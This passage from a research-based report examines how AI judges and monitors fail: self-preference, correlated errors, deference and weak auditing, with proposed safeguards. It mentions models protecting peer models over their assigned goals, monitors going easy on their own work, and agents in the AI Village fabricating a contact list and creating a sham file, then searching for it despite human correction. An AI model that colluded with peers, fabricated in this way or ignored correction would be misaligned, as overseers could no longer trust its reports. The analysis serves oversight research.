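Hiding the author is easy and removes the effect of labels like "your own". It does much less to stop judges from favoring their own style, since the medical judges favored themselves just as much when they saw no names. Rewriting all the answers in one style helps more, and cut self-preference by a third to a half according to Żatuchin's summary of *Beyond the Surface* (2025). The model that does the rewriting should probably be unrelated to any of the judges, since a related judge could favor its style.

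Asking judges narrower questions can also reduce self-preference. Yang and colleagues had four self-favoring judges compare answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, with the majority deciding the winner. This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5%. Asking for an explanation before the verdict sometimes increased it.

Rotating judges deals with a different problem, that some judges are more generous than others. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, propose having a model answer each question several times and giving each answer to the next judge in a fixed cycle. Suppose there are K judges, n questions and B judge calls per question. Let g be the variance among a model's answers to the same question, b the variance in the judges' generosity toward that model, and e the remaining noise. Apart from differences between questions, which affect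 all three methods equally, the variance of the model's average score is

- one randomly chosen judge per answer: (g + b + e) / nB
- all K judges on each answer: (Kg + e) / nB
- rotation: (g + e) / nB

Rotation cancels the differences in generosity between judges, as a full panel does, but covers more answers with the same number of calls. Zhu and colleagues tested it on a general conversation benchmark, using five models that also served as the judges. With five calls per question, a single judge's top model differed from the full panel's choice in 51% of trials. The figure was 33% for random assignment, 27% for the full panel judging one answer, and 20% for rotation.

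Rotation reproduces the panel's average scores, including the favoritism in them. In the example with families A, B and C, B's answers would average 7.33, because judges A and C give them 7 and judge B gives them 8. A newcomer with no judge on the panel that received 7 from everyone would rank below B, even though judges A and C scored the two equally. A developer could keep judges from grading their own family, but would then have to adjust for how generously the remaining judges grade.

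Tasks with checkable answers, such as writing code that a program can test, avoid some of these problems. The program can replace the judge or show whether the judge is right to prefer its own answer. According to Żatuchin's summary, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that most of strong judges' self-preference on such tasks was justified because their answers were correct.

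Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, used a program to identify real improvements to drafts written by four mid-tier models. The models accepted these corrections about as readily as a model that had not written the draft, although the study could not rule out a difference of up to about 13 percentage points. When the models rejected a good correction to their own draft, 97% of the reasons they gave were a supposed flaw rather than a preference for the original.

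Precise criteria are not enough to prevent self-preference if an AI judge decides whether an answer meets them. Pombal and colleagues found self-preference even with rubrics of objective yes-or-no questions. On checkable tasks, developers can measure the bias by comparing how often a judge passes its own failed answers with how often it passes equally flawed answers from other models. The results may not carry over to essays or medical advice, where style can influence the grade more.

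## What these biases do to AI oversight of AI

Developers increasingly use AI systems to check other AI systems. This works only if the checker detects the other system's mistakes and reports them. Bias can interfere with both steps. A checker that resembles the other system may make the same mistake, and one that detects the mistake may still fail to report it when a majority disagrees, or when the other system has a high-status title or belongs to the same model family.

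### Four schemes and what they assume

In monitoring, one model reads another's actions, and sometimes its reasoning, and alerts a person if something looks wrong. A developer who relies on this assumes that the monitor can detect problems the other model missed or caused. The monitor must also judge an action the same way no matter who took it.

On a panel of judges, several models assess the same work, and a rule such as a majority vote combines their verdicts. A panel improves on its members only if they make different mistakes. It also has to be impartial as a group, so that one judge's preference for its own model family doesn't decide close cases.

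In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers, and a judge, either a person or a third model, decides between them. The judge can know less than the debaters because each debater has a reason to point out the other's errors. But if both debaters hold the same mistaken belief, or one defers to the other, the judge never hears the objection. Debate also depends on the judge responding to the arguments and ignoring the names attached to them.

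In a chain of reviewers, each reviewer reads the work and often the earlier reviewers' comments. The scheme depends on every approval reflecting a fresh check, but a reviewer that copies an earlier approval can start a cascade in which later reviewers do the same.

### Five monitors that miss the same problems

Suppose each of five monitors misses a problem 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least three miss it is

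10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 5.8%

and the probability that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%.

Now suppose all five monitors share one verdict half the time and err independently the rest of the time. A majority then misses the problem with probability 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 5.8% ≈ 12.9%, and all five miss it with probability 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 0.03% ≈ 10%. The table also includes false-alarm rates, assuming each monitor wrongly flags 5% of harmless actions.

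| | One monitor | Five, independent | Five, sharing a verdict half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority misses a problem | 20% | 5.8% | 12.9% |
| All miss a problem | 20% | 0.03% | 10.0% |
| Majority flags a harmless action | 5% | 0.1% | 2.6% |
| At least one flags a harmless action | 5% | 22.6% | 13.8% |

If a person investigates every alarm, a problem gets through only when every monitor misses it, and shared verdicts make that about 300 times more likely. Adding monitors doesn't solve this, because whenever they share a verdict, a hundred monitors are no better than one. Neither miss rate can therefore fall below 10%.

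Unanimous approval is much weaker evidence when the monitors' verdicts aren't independent. Suppose 10% of actions have a problem, and that one monitor's approval lowers the chance of a problem to 2.3%. Five approvals lower it to about 0.005% if the monitors are independent, but only to 1.3% if they share a verdict half the time.

The calculation for three debating agents extends to n monitors. If ρ is the average correlation between their errors, they carry about as much information as

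n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. In the example ρ is 0.5, so five monitors are worth 1.7. As n grows, the value approaches 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

The correlation alone doesn't determine how often a panel fails. Consider a panel with the same miss rate and correlation as the one in the table, but whose misses overlap because some problems are much harder to spot than others. If difficulty follows a beta distribution, a majority would miss 17.9% of problems and all five monitors would miss 5.9%. This panel does worse than the one in the table when the majority decides, but better when any monitor can raise the alarm.

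### How much real judges overlap

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second dataset of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This overlap weakens a panel of models whatever the cause, but it doesn't prove that the models reason alike, because some wrong options are more plausible than others.

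Correlated errors can greatly weaken a panel of judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer for each of 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, making the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, but Kohli estimated that a panel of equally accurate judges with independent errors would have reached about 94%. The best single judge scored 71.8%, and on two similar datasets the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. However, an operator can identify the best judge only by testing the judges on questions with known answers.

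When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with roughly 0.02% for independent judges. Asking them to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Many of the items were ambiguous, so some of these errors may be defensible readings that most people did not share. But on a separate test with fixed correct answers, which asked which of two answers was better, the nine judges were worth only 2.0 independent judges.

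The errors of newer and more accurate judges may overlap even more. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges on 400 pairs of answers. They picked the better answer about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. By the same formula, a hundred judges with that correlation would be equivalent to fewer than two. The errors of five small open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.20, but those models were right only 66% of the time.

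Faulty reference answers could explain part of the overlap in errors among the strongest judges. Suppose three judges are each wrong 5% of the time, independently, and 3% of the reference answers are wrong. Each judge would appear 92% accurate, and their errors would appear to have a correlation of 0.33, because all three usually disagree with a wrong reference answer. Hossain and colleagues found that reversing up to 10% of the reference answers hardly changed their estimate, but they tested this on ten less accurate judges, whose many real errors would hide the effect. The true error correlation among the three strongest judges may be well below 0.56.

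### Lenience toward similar models

A judge that shares a model's mistakes will also tend to grade that model too generously. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine judges mark 39 models' written answers to difficult academic questions without an answer key. They measured the similarity of two models as

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

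where expected agreement is what two models of the same accuracy would reach if they answered independently. A score of 0 means that the models are no more alike than their accuracy implies.

All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. The correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after adjusting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as right and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. But the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

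A judge may approve a wrong answer without favoring its author, simply because it makes the same mistake when checking. Hiding the author's name doesn't prevent this. The problem may also grow as models improve. Goel and colleagues studied 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

A small bias can decide close comparisons. Awuni and colleagues measured an average family preference of 6.7 points, which was larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighboring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a public ranking.

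Monitors can also be too lenient toward their own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports this in models that rate the correctness or risk of an action from 0 to 10. The researchers isolated the effect by presenting the same action in the conversation either as an unlabeled proposal or as the model's own earlier output. Monitors could also be lenient toward models from their own family, since some models treat peers better when those peers carry the family's name, but the evidence for this in monitoring is weak. A monitor could also act to protect the model it is watching, since *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that every model tested sometimes put another model's survival ahead of its own assigned goal.

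### When the overseer is the weaker model

An operator may use a small, cheap model to check a more capable one. Kim and colleagues provide the closest evidence on how well this works. They used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others, and found that the judges overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones.

Suppose a judge grades answers by comparing them with its own, and that it answers 70% of questions correctly, while a weaker model answers 50% correctly and a stronger one 90%. Suppose also that each model misses every question that a more accurate one misses, and that two models that are both wrong give the same answer 60% of the time. The judge then marks the weaker model right on 50% + 0.6 × 30% = 68% of questions and the stronger one on 70% + 0.6 × 10% = 76%, so a real gap of 40 points appears as 8 in its grades. A judge that reads the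 stronger model's reasoning might do better, because it could recognize a good argument for an answer it had not reached itself.

Status could cause a different error, in which a monitor raises fewer alarms when its prompt describes the other model as stronger or more senior. Researchers do not appear to have tested this, so it is an inference from the experiments on deference. In those experiments, titles strongly affected some models and barely affected others, and stronger models argued more persuasively for wrong answers. A weak monitor that finds a flaw might therefore withdraw its objection after a well-argued reply, even if the prompt never mentions rank.

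Deferring to another model can be sensible for a teammate but wrong for a monitor. Suppose half the programs in a batch contain a flaw, a monitor is right about a program 70% of the time, and the model that wrote it is right 90% of the time. If the monitor sees a flaw and the author sees none, the chance that the flaw is real is 21%. A teammate that has to choose one answer should accept the author's. But if a missed flaw is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, the monitor should report anything with more than about a 5% chance of being a flaw. If only 10% of the programs were flawed, the chance would fall to 3%, too low to justify an alarm. The operator should set the threshold based on the harm from each kind of error and the frequency of flaws, and ask the monitor to report its doubts without settling who is right.

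Smaller models can still help train larger ones. Goel and colleagues trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from models of 1 to 3 billion. Across 15 tasks, the larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the smaller models' 79.2%. Gains were greater when the two models made different mistakes. However, the smaller models had already been trained for each task, so they started out more accurate than the larger ones.

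### Auditors from the same or another family

If related models share mistakes, an auditor from another family should catch more of them. *Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on academic questions whose prompts contained a misleading cue about one option. The cue was a claim that most people had chosen that option, an expert endorsement, an irrelevant remark or the user's own preference. Qwen2.5-72B answered first. An auditor, which was not warned about bias, then read the same prompt along with Qwen's reasoning and answer, and gave the final answer. The table shows how often the final answer was right, with each figure based on 200 questions.

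| Auditor | Majority | Expert | Irrelevant remark | User's preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 66.5% | 95.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o | 88.7% | 82.8% | 94.0% | 64.0% |
| GLM-5 | 57.5% | 71.5% | 93.0% | 89.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 72.5% | 62.0% | 90.5% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.5% | 58.5% | 79.0% | 69.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 40.0% | 50.0% | 80.5% | 71.5% |

When the prompt claimed majority support for an option, four of the five auditors lowered accuracy compared with no audit. Repeating Qwen's answers would have scored about 83%, but Kimi's audit scored 40.0%, so it must have replaced many right answers with wrong ones. Yet Kimi scored 87.5% when it answered the questions on its own with the same cue, so a model's own resistance to a bias is evidently a poor guide to how well it audits others.

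Wang and colleagues conclude that same-family auditing is not enough, but their evidence is thin because they tested only one such chain, in which Qwen2.5-72B audited the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. That chain averaged 80.7% across the four cues, better than every other chain in the table except GPT-4o's, which averaged 82.4%. Because it started from a different model than the other chains, it can't show whether an auditor from the same family would have audited the 72B model better or worse than one from another family. A fair test would give the same Qwen2.5-72B answers to auditors from the Qwen family and from other families.

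The study's results are a stronger reason to test each pairing. The researchers used half the questions to estimate which auditor worked best for each cue, and the other half to test the choice. A selection rule that gave half its weight to these measured results scored 88.4%, against 82.4% for always using GPT-4o and 80.5% for no audit. Without those results, the rule scored 66.0%. It picked Kimi every time, because Kimi differed most from Qwen and resisted the cues well on its own. To use the full rule, an operator must know which kind of cue a prompt contains, and often won't.

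Replacing the first model can also be simpler than auditing it. In a related task, models chose between two responses after the user stated a preference. An audit by GPT-4o raised Qwen's accuracy from 25.5% to 53.0%, but GPT-4o alone scored 58.5%.

### Debate compared with reconsidering alone

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested whether discussion among copies of one model is worthwhile. Teams of ten copies answered hard math problems or exam questions over three rounds, and a vote decided the team's answer. In debate, each agent read the other nine agents' answers, confidence ratings and shortened reasoning. In self-correction, each agent saw only its own previous answer. In the table, agreement is the average share of agents that gave the most common answer.

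| Task and model | Accuracy, debate | Accuracy, self-correction | Agreement, debate | Agreement, self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 61.0% | 83.5% | 73.0% |
| Math, Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 48.3% | 42.3% | 55.2% |
| Math, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 41.0% | 67.6% | 46.5% |
| Exams, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 66.7% | 90.1% | 81.7% |
| Exams, Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 83.5% | 84.1% |
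| Exams, Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 47.7% | 79.6% | 64.0% |

Debate was less accurate in all six comparisons and used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens. The two gaps for Llama were not statistically significant. For Qwen on math, the published significance test compares debate with a different control, in which agents read reasoning about unrelated problems. That control scored 63.2%, significantly better than debate.

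In the four comparisons with Qwen and Llama, debate increased agreement without making the team more accurate, so agreement was again a poor sign of reliability.

The vote also discarded some right answers. In Ministral's exam debates, at least one agent had the right answer 81.0% of the time, but the team was right only 62.0% of the time. Some of those right answers were probably lucky guesses, though, since if ten agents guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 94% of the time.

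These results come from small models, and each agent saw at most 140 tokens of a peer's reasoning. That limit may be part of the reason Ministral agents abandoned 70% of their right answers in math after reading their peers. The agents also discussed as equals, whereas debaters before a judge have opposing sides to defend. The experiment is therefore better evidence about unguided discussion among reviewers than about debate as an oversight scheme. It suggests that developers who want a real debate must give the debaters a reason to keep disagreeing.

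### Why imperfect checks can still be worthwhile

A correlated panel still catches problems that would otherwise go unnoticed. In the example with shared verdicts, a majority vote of five monitors missed 12.9% of problems, compared with 20% for a single monitor. That improvement may be too small to justify five times the computation, but even a single monitor that catches 80% of problems is much better than no monitor.

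Human judges share errors too. Kohli estimated that ten people judging the same kinds of sentence pairs provide as much information as 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges. That is about twice the figure for the nine models, but people are far slower and more expensive.

People can also use disagreement among AI judges to choose which verdicts to check. Kohli's nine judges split on 681 of the 1,000 main items, and those items contained 251 of the panel's 280 errors. If people had checked the split items and corrected every mistake, the error rate would have fallen from 28.0% to 2.9%. But they would have had to read about two thirds of the items, many of them ambiguous, so this would have saved only a modest amount of work. Where judges agree more often, people would have less to read, but more of the errors could be in the unanimous verdicts. People could check a random sample of those to estimate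 how often they are wrong.

### Design choices and the Australian advice

The Australian government has funded two reports on these risks, both by the Gradient Institute, a research organization. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists conformity and the shared weaknesses of similar models among six ways a group of agents can fail. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) adds specific remedies. The government states that the 2026 report doesn't commit it to any course of action, so the remedies are expert advice, not official policy.

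To prevent what they call false consensus, Reid and colleagues recommend that agents give their first answers without seeing the others' and that the order of contributions vary. In the panel example, one or two of the five independent monitors catch a problem that the majority misses in 5.8% of cases. If discussion then leads them to adopt the majority's verdict, unanimous misses rise from 0.03% to 5.8%, even though the majority's verdict never changes. An operator who keeps the first verdicts can still investigate the minority's alarms.

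Responding to every alarm would mean investigating 22.6% of harmless actions. Requiring two alarms out of five would cut that to 2.3%, and the panel would miss only 0.7% of problems if errors were independent. If the monitors shared one verdict half the time, the panel would miss 10.3%, since collecting verdicts separately doesn't remove mistakes the monitors already have in common. Discussion after the verdicts are collected can still help, especially if each monitor has seen different evidence.

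Hiding identities removes the effect of names and titles, but not the effect of style or shared errors. When a monitor reviews its own work, the operator should also hide that authorship by presenting the work as an unlabeled proposal in a new conversation. The operator should keep a private record of which model produced what.

Reid and colleagues also advise using a range of models and prompts. The evidence for mixing model families is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. Among Kohli's judges, the average correlation was 0.44 within families and 0.39 between them, and the three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different families. Keeping only the best judge from each family cut the panel from nine judges to seven and reduced its value from 2.2 independent judges to 1.9. The smaller panel size accounts for a small part of that drop.

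In Hossain and colleagues' tests, mixing strong and weak models did more to make the judges independent. Strong judges' errors had a correlation of about 0.4 with each other, whether or not the judges came from the same company, but only 0.07 with weak judges' errors. Adding five small models to six strong ones made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But a weak judge's independence is useful only if the judge is right often enough. On the main test, the larger panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strongest judges alone. On pairs of answers from a safety dataset, where the strong judges were much less accurate, the larger panel did better, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

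A public experiment called the AI Village shows that agents from different companies can still fail together. Reid and colleagues describe how OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people while organizing an event with other agents. When o3 asked for the list, a Claude Sonnet agent created an empty file with a fitting name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and four of them spent four days looking for it.

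Operators therefore do better to measure how much judges' mistakes overlap than to infer it from company names. They can test candidate judges on examples with trusted answers and look for shared mistakes. Kohli's estimates stabilized after about 200 items. More elaborate voting rules are no substitute, since the stable ones Kohli tried closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and one whose judges err independently. Hossain and colleagues' method for choosing a voting rule picked a plain majority on all eight outside datasets they tried.

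Responsibility should stay with the operator under any of these designs. When several agents have approved something, it can be unclear who accepted the risk, and the threat of dismissal or legal liability doesn't deter an agent. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each agent a lasting identity tied to a named person who answers for its behavior, logging what agents pass to one another, and checking the final result against the original task. That person also needs the time and authority to act. In the AI Village, people repeatedly told the agents that the contact list did not exist, but the agents kept searching for it until a person stopped them.
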